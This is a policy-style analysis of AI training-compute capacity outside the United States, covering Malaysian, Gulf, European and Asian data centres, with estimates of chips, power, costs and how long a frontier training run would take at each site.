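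A provider can easily cut off a tenant by closing its accounts or disconnecting the site, and the Malaysian government could order the operator to do so or shut off the power. The US government would mostly have to work through them. When it tightened controls on shipments to Chinese companies abroad earlier in 2026, it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had or ban anyone from servicing those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Under the new rule, providers that continue without a licence risk "future export restrictions". Such restrictions would hurt a company like Oracle, which needs a constant supply of new chips, much more than a provider with one full site and no plans to expand.

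A Chinese company that lost access to a data centre abroad would keep whatever it had copied home. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the saved copy needed to restart a run might take up 100 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry in under a day. But the company would need a similar cluster in China to continue the run. The largest Chinese cluster in Epoch's published estimates, at Ulanqab, has less than half the computing power that Nusajaya had in January. The company's engineers would also have to adapt the software from Nvidia chips to Ascend chips.

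In a confrontation between Washington and Beijing, Chinese developers could therefore lose their rented capacity within days. A voluntary halt by the leading US labs might instead let them rent more, because the labs' cloud partners would be looking for new tenants. US officials would then have to decide whether to license Chinese tenants at data centres abroad. Chinese companies might not need a licence to rent idle chips inside the United States, unless Congress changes the law.

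## Projects in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, might come near the size a next-generation run needs, unlike the large sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Epoch projects no growth. Stargate UAE's builders finished the first two buildings in December 2026, after a year in which Iran damaged other data centres in the region and threatened this one. Saudi Arabia has announced more capacity but has built much less.

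### What the Gulf offers

Both countries have large gas reserves, strong sunshine, empty land, and state investment funds that can pay for a data centre long before it earns anything. The Abu Dhabi campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, according to the same document, but that closeness matters little for training.

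Energy is less of an advantage than it seems. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who says that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States and that the environment and small local workforce cause further problems. Epoch suggests that US companies plan data centres in the Gulf partly to win over Gulf investors, whose AI investments reportedly total up to $300 billion. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar exchange in which US firms get energy and capital and the Gulf states get technology.

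Both countries still lacked chips, which needed US approval. President Trump visited the region in May 2025 and announced a series of agreements. The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for advanced US technology, according to the Reuters story *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, with chips for up to 500 MW over five years (Evertiq, 2025). In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) argues that such deals encourage other countries to choose American technology over Chinese.

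Chip supply lagged behind the project announcements. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised Humain and G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the campus, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is roughly 88,000 H100e per company, a third of what a current-scale run needs. The US relaxed its rules for the UAE in 2026, and G42 no longer has to seek approval for every purchase, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg story in a Saudi newspaper. The US still sets conditions on who may use the chips.

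### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Under the May 2025 plan, G42 would build a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) and then operate it with US companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within that plan, with OpenAI as its tenant and a reported price of $30 billion. That is about $15,000 for each H100e that Epoch expects there in 2028, less than half of Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2. The budget is probably based on much cheaper chips in later buildings, or excludes some of the hardware.

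G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished the two buildings that will provide the first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and backup systems before the tenant relies on them. Completion of the buildings does not mean that chips have been installed, and there is no confirmed count of any installed so far.

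The table gives run times at 30% utilisation for the two stages Epoch AI projects, and for a case in which G42 fills the whole site with chips no more efficient than the first ones.

| Stage | Computing power | Current-scale run | Next-generation run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | 253,000 H100e | 100 days | More than 4 years |
| 1 GW, all with chips as efficient as the first | 1.27 million | 20 days | 310 days |
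| 1 GW, Epoch's projection for January 2028 | 2.02 million | 13 days | 193 days |

Epoch's projection relies on better chips as well as more buildings. The first phase would have about 1,265 H100e per megawatt. To reach 2 million H100e in total, the other 800 MW would need about 2,200 per megawatt, close to what Epoch expects at Meta's Hyperion site. If the whole site used today's chips, a next-generation run would take about ten months, slightly longer than Epoch considers worthwhile.

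The site doesn't have to meet the projection in full, however. A host willing to train for nine months would need about 1.4 million H100e, which would require roughly 730 MW if the later buildings had the newer chips.

Once the first phase is full and working, the UAE will have about as much computing power at one site as OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-6 Astra. Outside the United States, only Nusajaya is known to have more. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman. At the same efficiency, that would add about 126,000 H100e, half of what a current-scale run needs.

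### Attacks and threats in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the damage disrupted banking and payments and that AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region and called them legitimate military infrastructure.

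In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack.

The danger continued after a two-week ceasefire in April. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. The United States and Iran exchanged further strikes around the start of September.

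None of these attacks is publicly known to have hit an AI training cluster, but a large training run would be more vulnerable than the cloud services they disrupted. A cloud company can move a bank's software to another region, but few other places could take over a next-generation run, which needs millions of H100e on one network. An attacker could also stop the run without destroying the chips, by damaging a substation or cooling plant. A 193-day run started in Abu Dhabi on 1 March 2026 would have ended on 10 September, after all the attacks described above.

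### The plan to disperse the campus

The UAE is revising the campus plan in response, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September. Four of them said that a network of data centres across the country would now probably replace the single 10-square-mile site. Officials are also considering:

- drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete
- backup power and cooling
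- some underground buildings, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

G42 did not confirm any of this. It said work was going as planned and the project's details were under "continuous review". Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final decision, or how much the changes would cost or delay the project.

The first phase will reportedly continue at its present site, with some added protection. The Straits Times uses "first phase" to mean the whole 1 GW of Stargate UAE, so dispersal would mostly affect the other 4 GW. If that is right, Epoch's 2-million projection could still hold after the redesign.

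The redesign from a single 5 GW campus to a dispersed network may still prevent the UAE from hosting a next-generation run. Finishing such a run in 100 days would take about 3.9 million H100e, or roughly 1.8 GW of the newer chips. The 5 GW campus could have provided that at one site. A dispersed network might have enough chips in total, but engineers would have to link several sites for one run, which is much harder.

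### Investors and suppliers

Companies building in the Gulf say demand has held up. Khazna, a developer looking for tenants, said it had seen no slowdown in customers' orders or confidence, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. Better evidence is that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals. Jacopo Piccelli of FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data centre operators in the region, told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred but foreign ones were divided, with some waiting to see what happens.

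Foreign money and tenants matter most for Stargate UAE. Winston Ma, an investor and New York University professor, warned that Gulf funds could build and power data centres but, without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, might end up with expensive buildings and no servers. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites abroad, but it says it is making good progress in the UAE, and there is no public sign that it intends to leave.

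An article from the World Economic Forum (2026) argues that investors will remember the war even if it cools quickly, and may favour places that are safer and easier to insure. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Gulf governments will carry on because AI is too important to their economic plans. They could both be right, because state funds may keep building while war-risk insurance and cautious foreign partners make each project slower and more expensive.

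The war also affects supplies. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped in the war's first weeks. Chips can travel by air, but transformers, generators and cooling units usually come by ship. Builders can unload them at Fujairah, on the UAE's coast outside the Gulf, and truck them to Abu Dhabi at extra cost. Closed airspace would be a bigger problem for the chips and the foreign engineers who install them.

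### Whether the 2028 date holds

The January 2028 date for the full gigawatt now looks optimistic. The US and UAE governments announced the start of construction in May 2025, so the first 200 MW took about 19 months to reach commissioning. The remaining 800 MW would have to be working within another 13 months, and crews are only now mobilising for the next phase.

Builders have worked that fast before at Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI's timeline shows growth from about 130,000 H100e in September 2025 to a million in November 2026, which took roughly 720 MW of IT power. But most of the buildings there were already under construction when the first one opened. Abilene's builders also didn't have to work near a war or add air defences.

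If Khazna started all the remaining buildings now and each took 19 months, they would be ready around mid-2028. If it builds them in stages, the site may not be complete until 2029. These dates are rough, and Epoch's detailed satellite image of the site, from November 2025, is too old to show whether work on any later buildings has already begun.

The first phase is much more likely to be completed than the rest of the campus. Khazna had planned to open it in the fourth quarter of 2026 and will probably do so on time or slightly late. Even if the rest of the campus stalls, the UAE should be able to host a current-scale training run during 2027.

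### Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia

Humain says it is on schedule to build more than 6 GW of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, but the projects with known sizes and dates add up to far less.

| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First AMD cluster | Unclear | Serving customers by September 2026 |
| Expansion with Nvidia | 84 MW | Installation due to start in late 2026 |
| Second AMD phase | Up to 250 MW | Due in the second half of 2027 |
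| Oxagon campus | 100 MW under construction; 360 MW or more planned | Opening in stages from late 2027 |
| AI zone with AWS | Up to 50 MW | Due by 2028 |
| Data centre for xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025; progress unclear |

Excluding the xAI project, which has no clear date, the projects total about 740 MW, an eighth of the target. The true total may be lower because some of the chips could be going into the same buildings.

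Only the first AMD cluster is definitely working. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the cluster uses AMD's MI355X, a competitor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that customers can rent it for training and inference. AMD, Cisco and Humain aim to reach 1 GW together by 2030. If the 250 MW due next year is at one site and the chips are as efficient as those planned for Stargate UAE's first phase, that site would have about 316,000 H100e, enough for a current-scale run.

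Humain's Nvidia orders are also much smaller than the headline figures. By early 2026, Nvidia was to supply up to 600,000 chips, according to CSIS. The expansion of up to 84 MW that Humain announced in October comes to about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), with Blackwell Ultra first and the newer Vera Rubin generation in 2027. Even at the efficiency Epoch expects from the later buildings in Abu Dhabi, 84 MW would support only about 186,000 H100e. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed US customer will take 50 MW of the expansion.

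Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast in the new development of Neom, is probably the most important Saudi site for a future run. Humain and the data centre developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW there, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives the planned total as 360 MW, which may be one part or an earlier stage of the same campus. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW.

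The training runs Oxagon could host depend on which of those totals it reaches. With chips as good as those that Epoch projects for Abu Dhabi in 2028, 360 MW would support about 800,000 H100e, enough to finish a current-scale run in about a month or a next-generation run in 16 months. At 1.5 GW, the site could finish a next-generation run in about four months, but no date has been published for reaching that size. DataVolt is trying to build its $1 billion data centre at Neom faster so that it can sell computing power abroad, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026). A billion dollars would pay for only a small part of a 1.5 GW campus.

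Oxagon is on the opposite side of Saudi Arabia from Iran, and ships can reach it without passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Its data links are more exposed, because many of the region's undersea cables run through the Red Sea. Damage to those cables would disrupt services for foreign users more than it would disrupt a training run.

Amazon's other Saudi project is a $5.3 billion cloud region with three groups of data centres, due to open in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). It will mostly give Saudi customers ordinary cloud services within the country. Microsoft planned to open a similar region in November, and neither project is evidence of a large training cluster.

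Humain's funding is also modest for a company with a 6 GW target. Its main owner is Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, and Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts the state oil company Aramco's stake at 49%. In September, Humain was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At $40,000 per Nvidia B300, the chips alone for a current-scale run would cost about $4 billion.

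In November, a Saudi state lender agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. About $293 million of that is for chips, enough for around 25 MW of computing, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could supply up to 1 GW, forty times as much. Nexithon Technologies takes this as a sign that Saudi Arabia lacks timely grid connections more than it lacks chips. Humain could equally be building the cheap, slow infrastructure first and waiting until it has customers to buy expensive chips.

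### Electricity demand and national supply

At its full 5 GW, the UAE campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). By the same ratio, Stargate UAE's 1 GW would take about 5% and its first 200 MW about 1%. If the 5 GW covers only computing hardware, cooling in the Gulf's heat could push those shares higher.

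The national electricity supply should therefore be enough for a next-generation run at Stargate UAE, but the full 5 GW would require new power stations as well as new power lines. Splitting the capacity among several sites may make that easier by spreading demand over several parts of the grid, though each site would need its own connection and backup.

Saudi Arabia's electricity system is larger and generates more than 400 terawatt-hours a year. Running 6 GW of computing continuously would use about 53 terawatt-hours a year, roughly an eighth of that. A next-generation run at Oxagon would need less than a third of the 6 GW, but Neom is far from the main cities and their power lines, so national totals are a poor guide to how soon Humain could get enough power to the site.

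### What local developers could do with it

Gulf developers have the money for a current-scale run but not the experience. Renting the chips would cost $0.9 to $1.8 billion, a small sum next to MGX's new fund. The best-known local model is probably Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained in 2023. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8e24 FLOP, about 1/340 of a current-scale run. On the baseline assumptions, the first phase of Stargate UAE could do those 3.8e24 FLOP in seven hours.

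The other local developers are the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which has released the K2 family of models; G42, which helped develop the Arabic-English model Jais; and Humain, whose ALLaM models focus on Arabic. None is known to have trained a model close in size to the largest US ones. G42 has some experience as a tenant of large clusters. Epoch AI lists G42 and Anthropic as users of Lake Mariner, a data centre in New York State, but does not say what G42 runs there.

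These developers could probably scale up existing methods if they hired a few dozen engineers who had worked on frontier runs. A halt at the leading US labs might make such engineers easier to find, although the war makes it harder to recruit them to the Gulf. The developers would also need spare computing power for experiments.

They would also need permission, because the 2025 agreement reserves the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. For the next few years, G42 and Humain are therefore more likely to host another company's frontier run than to train their own frontier model.

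## France, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe

European companies have trained larger and more widely used models than Gulf companies have, but no European site is yet big enough for a frontier training run at today's scale. The first site likely to pass 250,000 H100 equivalents is at Sines in Portugal, and Microsoft has the right to use its chips. Mistral AI, a Paris company and Europe's best-known independent developer, has at most a third of that computing power in its own clusters. It has booked space on a much larger campus that should open in 2028.

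### Large sites with US tenants

Epoch AI projects that Sines will grow from 32,000 H100e in April 2026 to 472,000 by the end of September 2027. Nscale owns the chips there and also supplies Microsoft at other sites. GuruFocus' *Nscale Signs Landmark Deal with Microsoft for 200,000 NVIDIA GPUs* reports that about 104,000 of the 200,000 GB300s in one contract will go to a campus in Texas. Those alone equal about 260,000 H100e, so Nscale may pass the current-scale bar in the United States before it does in Europe.

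The other 96,000 chips would equal about 240,000 H100e, but Nscale planned to divide them among several European sites. One is in Narvik, northern Norway, where hydropower is cheap. Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced the project in 2025, with OpenAI as the first customer and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Microsoft later signed a $6.2 billion contract for capacity there. CoreWeave's Norwegian cluster has only a fifth of the computing power that a current-scale run needs.

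If Microsoft gave up Sines, Nscale could offer the chips to a European developer, subject to any conditions under US law. But owners of large clusters usually want multi-year contracts. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, renting all 472,000 H100e for a year would cost at least $6.2 billion, about seven times the lowest estimate for one current-scale run.

### Mistral's working clusters

Mistral's main training site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In March 2026, it borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 GB300s for the site, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, said the deal would bring Mistral's powered capacity to 44 MW and that the site would open in the second quarter. By late May, w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans,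 forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) was describing Bruyères as an existing 40 MW training site. Mistral also planned to have a 10 MW site for serving models, at nearby Les Ulis, in full operation by the third quarter.

The 13,800 GB300 chips equal about 34,500 H100e, 14% of what a current-scale run needs. Mistral may have more, because NVIDIA says the company's first deployment, with 18,000 GB200 systems, is already working. If each "system" is one chip and none overlap with the GB300s, the total is about 79,500 H100e. They would need roughly 68 MW at Colossus 2's efficiency, well above the 44 MW that Linklaters gives. Some of the chips may be in another company's building, or the two chip counts may partly describe the same plan.

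On the baseline assumptions, a current-scale run would take about two years with the smaller number and ten and a half months with the larger one. Both exceed Epoch's nine-month limit.

### The campus at Fouju

In May 2025, MGX of Abu Dhabi, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced Campus AI, a joint venture to build what became a 1.4 GW project in Fouju. The village has 650 people and is about 40 km south-east of Paris. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP story, puts the cost at €50 billion.

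Campus AI buys the land, builds the substation and roads, and invests alongside the companies that develop the data centres, according to *Campus AI enters the implementation phase* (2026) by Eiffage, a French construction company. It does not plan to run one giant computer. In June 2026, Eiffage won the contract for the substation and shared infrastructure, worth just over €120 million, a tiny part of the project's total. World Construction Network reports that the campus will have up to 12 data centre buildings and that the first phases should open from 2028.

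The grid contract is a better guide to the pace than the €50 billion. RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, agreed to supply the campus in stages (RTE, 2026). The table assumes that cooling and other overhead add 30% to the IT power, and that the chips provide 2,200 H100e per megawatt, about what Epoch expects from the later buildings at Stargate UAE.

| Grid power | Due | Possible computing power | Current-scale run | Next-generation run |
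|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | End of 2027 | 410,000 H100e | 62 days | 2.6 years |
| 700 MW | Before the end of 2029 | 1.2 million | 21 days | 330 days |
| 1,400 MW | No date | 2.4 million | 11 days | 165 days |

The first stage would be enough for a current-scale run if one developer had all of it. A next-generation run would be possible only once the final stage is complete, and would need most of the campus.

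Mistral has secured a much smaller share, 96 MW, which could grow to 200 MW. La Clé Publique reports that service should begin in early 2028. With chips as efficient as those in the table, 96 MW of IT power would support about 211,000 H100e, enough to finish a current-scale run in four months. With today's chips, it would support about 115,000, and the run would take more than seven months.

Opponents could delay the campus. The regional environmental authority called its scale "extraordinary", and the campus faced six legal challenges by October 2026, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. The partners nevertheless plan to expand Campus AI to 3 GW across France and were about to choose a second site in June, according to Gulf Today (2026).

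### A gigawatt project that changed hands

Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in Oxford, shows that a signed announcement can mean little. In February 2025, it signed a memorandum with the French government for a 1 GW supercomputer. The first phase would cost €10 billion, hold nearly 500,000 chips and open in 2026, according to DCD, a data centre trade publication. Epoch's older cluster database listed the project as "likely", with 1.3 million H100e, five times what a current-scale run needs.

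In March 2026, Fluidstack abandoned the site at Bosquel, in northern France. It also left a second French project involving Mistral, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). The company had found more business in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic.

The site itself kept its value because RTE had marked it for a quick grid connection. A joint venture between the Japanese investor SoftBank and the French company Sesterce has since won the right to build 1 GW there, according to StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026*. The project is part of SoftBank's pledge to develop 5 GW in France. SoftBank is also the preferred bidder for a 400 MW data centre at Bouchain, on land owned by the state power company EDF. Either site could pass the current-scale bar,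 but the chips might not go to a European developer. In the United States, SoftBank owns two planned sites where OpenAI will be the tenant.

Another 400 MW project, at Gauriaguet near Bordeaux, is also still only a plan. It would use as much electricity each year as 730,000 households, according to *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest* (Loupia, 2026).

### What nuclear power and fast-track sites contribute

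France exported about 90 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2024. The Fouju campus would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year if it drew its full 1.4 GW all the time, so France could supply it without building a new power station. Nuclear reactors generate about two-thirds of the country's electricity, and they suit training runs well because both run steadily day and night.

A national electricity surplus helps a data centre only if the local grid can deliver the power. A site drawing several hundred megawatts needs its own substation and a nearby high-voltage line with spare capacity, and both can take longer to build than the data centre. RTE's fast-track procedure addresses this by offering quick connections only in a few places where the grid can already supply a very large new customer. The energy regulator approved the procedure in spring 2025, and Fouju was the first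 site to sign up. If RTE keeps to the contract, the campus will have its first 240 MW less than two years after signing.

Old power station sites offer a similar shortcut because they usually already have high-capacity power lines. EDF has offered developers four of its own sites, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*.

### British projects and the grid queue

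The largest AI cluster planned for Britain would have been less than a quarter of the size needed for a current-scale run. Nscale intended to install 23,040 GB300s at Loughton, north-east of London, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). That is about 58,000 H100e. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had called it the country's "largest sovereign AI data center", although its main tenant was to be Microsoft.

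Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's UK AI supercomputer project in October 2026 after learning that the site might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). Nscale still hopes to build the supercomputer using other sources of energy. High electricity prices and long waits for grid connections are also holding up several similar British projects, according to Williams's *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project* (2026).

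The wait is so long partly because British grid companies have traditionally offered connections in the order that developers applied. Applying costs little compared with building, so a serious project can be stuck behind many that will never go ahead. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the queue of large electricity users tripled from 41 to 125 GW, nearly three times the country's peak demand. Current reforms should give priority to projects that are ready to build, but a site may still need new lines.

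Electricity is also expensive in the UK, where industrial users paid about 26 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2023, roughly four times the US price. At those prices, powering and cooling GB200s for a 100-day current-scale run would cost about $180 million more than in the US. A government that badly wanted the run might accept the extra cost, but an investor would have to pay it for as long as the cluster operated, at about $650 million a year. That would be on top of some $8 billion to build a site of that size at Colossus 2's cost per H100e.

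The government hopes to address both problems with AI Growth Zones, where it promises easier planning permission and help with grid connections. They include Culham in Oxfordshire, a group of sites in north-east England, two zones in Wales and one in Lanarkshire, Scotland. The government also plans electricity discounts of up to 2.4 pence per kilowatt-hour in some zones, which would close about an eighth of the gap with US prices. The zones provide land and faster approvals, but developers still have to find the chips and tenants.

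Stargate UK was supposed to use one of them. In September 2025, OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced plans for up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, which could later grow to 31,000, at sites including Cobalt Park in the north-east. OpenAI paused the project in spring 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Even 31,000 GB300s would have provided only about 78,000 H100e.

Britain has Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each containing one chip of the H100's generation and counting as about one H100e. A current-scale run would take nearly 13 years on it. The government wants to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but twenty Isambards would have only about 109,000 H100e.

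Permit problems can also stop a project that has good power and a rich tenant. In November 2026, the Walloon regional government in Belgium halted work on a Google data centre near Charleroi. *Google a dû suspendre le chantier d'un data center en Belgique* (Loupia, 2026) reports that inspectors had found a nearly finished three-hectare building with no valid permit.

### JUPITER, the gigafactories and Germany

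Europe's largest public AI machine is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. It cost about €500 million, opened in September 2025 and has about 24,000 GH200s. A current-scale run would take almost three years on it, and JUPITER's operators would have to turn away the climate scientists and other researchers who share it.

The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories would be ten times as large. In February 2025, the Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five of them, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. If those were GB300s, one gigafactory would have 250,000 H100e, the baseline for a current-scale run. Newer chips would raise the total well above that.

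The European Commission expected each AI gigafactory to cost €3 to €5 billion. That budget looks too small for 250,000 H100 equivalents, which would cost about €7 billion at Colossus 2's prices. Companies must provide most of the money. The EU will pay up to 17% of the capital cost, and the host countries must at least match its contribution.

An informal call in 2025 drew 76 gigafactory proposals from 16 countries. The proposals were not binding, and EU governments had to change the law governing their joint supercomputing programme before it could fund any of them. If its grid connection took as long as Fouju's, even a winner chosen by the end of 2026 would be unlikely to open before late 2028. A gigafactory would also have to serve many start-ups, companies and researchers, so a frontier developer would need an unusual agreement to use the whole machine for 100 days.

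Two private German projects could help sooner. Deutsche Telekom opened a data centre in Munich in early 2026 with about 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (25,000 H100e at most), mostly for industrial customers. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is spending €11 billion on a 200 MW data centre at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin, and aims to finish the first stage by the end of 2027. Schwarz has its own cloud business and could choose a European developer as its main tenant.

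### The largest sites a European developer could use

The table leaves out sites with US or unknown tenants. For future sites, the lower figure assumes chips as efficient as today's, and the higher one assumes the efficiency Epoch expects in 2028. Both assume the stated megawatts are all IT power, so they are too high if the megawatts include cooling.

| Site | Status | Computing power | Share of the current-scale baseline |
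|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's French clusters | Running | 34,500–79,500 H100e | 14–32% |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | Running | Up to 25,000 | 10% |
| JUPITER, Jülich | Running | 24,000 | 10% |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Running | 5,400 | 2% |
| Mistral at Fouju, 96 MW | Early 2028 | 115,000–211,000 | 46–84% |
| Mistral at Fouju, 200 MW | No firm date | 240,000–440,000 | 96–176% |
| Schwarz, Lübbenau, 200 MW | First stage due in late 2027 | 240,000–440,000 | 96–176% |
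| One EU gigafactory | Late 2028 at the earliest | About 250,000 | About 100% |

The working machines together have at most 134,000 H100e, just over half the baseline, and are spread across France and two other countries. By 2028 a European developer might have a choice of sites near or above the baseline. But if growth continues, a run of that size will by then be far smaller than the largest US runs.

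### Whether Mistral could fill a cluster

Mistral is the European developer with the clearest route to enough chips for a frontier training run. Unlike buyers in China or the Gulf, it doesn't appear to need a US export licence. Nvidia has invested in both Mistral and Campus AI, but Mistral still depends on one American supplier.

Money is the tighter limit. A current-scale cluster needs about 100,000 GB300s, seven times as many as Mistral bought for Bruyères. At $60,000 each, the price implied by Mistral's loan, the chips alone would cost about $6 billion. Mistral raised €3 billion ($3.4 billion) in September 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). That money also has to pay for research and expansion. Mistral's computing programme in France and Sweden has a total budget of €4 billion, which would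 cover about three-quarters of the chips if it were spent on nothing else.

Mistral is funding part of its European expansion by selling capacity in advance. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure, and Azure customers will use Mistral's data centres in France, according to Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. The agreement covers thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mistral is also asking large European companies to commit to buying several years of computing in "European Compute Units", according to Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026).

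These contracts make it easier to borrow for a large cluster, but the customers will expect to use it. If Microsoft and others took half of the 96 MW at Fouju, Mistral would have at most about 106,000 H100e there for its own training. A current-scale run using all of those chips would take eight months, leaving none for experiments during that time.

Mistral wants 200 MW across Europe by the end of 2027 and 1 GW by 2030, but the 2027 figure is a total for several sites. Bruyères and Les Ulis provide only about 50 MW, and Fouju should open just after the deadline. Unless the planned data centre in Sweden is very large, Mistral can meet the 2027 target only by counting capacity it has reserved but cannot yet use.

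Mistral could probably complete a current-scale run in 2028 if Fouju opens on time with new chips and the company keeps most of its 96 MW for several months. The 200 MW expansion would make that much easier. Other European developers would have to rent, and Schwarz's site at Lübbenau looks like their best chance of finding enough chips in one place without displacing a US tenant.

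## National computing programmes in Japan, South Korea and India

Governments in Japan, South Korea and India spend public money on AI chips for domestic developers. The resulting clusters are small, and none with a published chip count has even a quarter of the 250,000 H100 equivalents that a current-scale run needs. Private companies plan much larger sites for 2027 and 2028, but US companies have already claimed space at several of them.

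### What makes computing power sovereign

Governments call many AI projects "sovereign", including some that are merely on their territory. This section uses the word only for computing power that a state has bought, subsidised or guaranteed so that domestic developers can use it. Google's planned data centre at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, does not qualify because Google will decide what runs there. The Indian government could regulate the site or even seize it, but otherwise it has no say in who trains a model on it. Sovereign computing power can still use foreign hardware, and nearly all the chips in these programmes are American designs.

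South Korea buys chips, has cloud companies install and run them, and lets the companies keep some. In June 2026, three companies took on 9,704 Nvidia chips, 6,376 for the government's users and 3,328 for their own business, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행*. In India, private providers own the chips and the state pays part of the hourly price of using them. Japan gives cloud companies grants towards their hardware.

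To host a frontier run, South Korea's science ministry could reassign chips it already controls, but India's government would have to buy computing time from a dozen companies with other customers.

### Japan

Japan has built some of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers, but by May 2025 it played only a marginal role in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, opened near Tokyo in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The national research institute AIST runs it for universities, companies and public projects. A frontier training run at current scale would take more than eleven years on it.

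The telecom company SoftBank has more chips, with a total of more than 10,000 after it completed a cluster of about 4,000 Nvidia B200s in July 2025. At roughly 2.3 H100e per B200, that cluster has about 9,200 H100e, less than 4% of what a current-scale run requires. SoftBank trains its own Japanese-language models and rents computing power to other companies.

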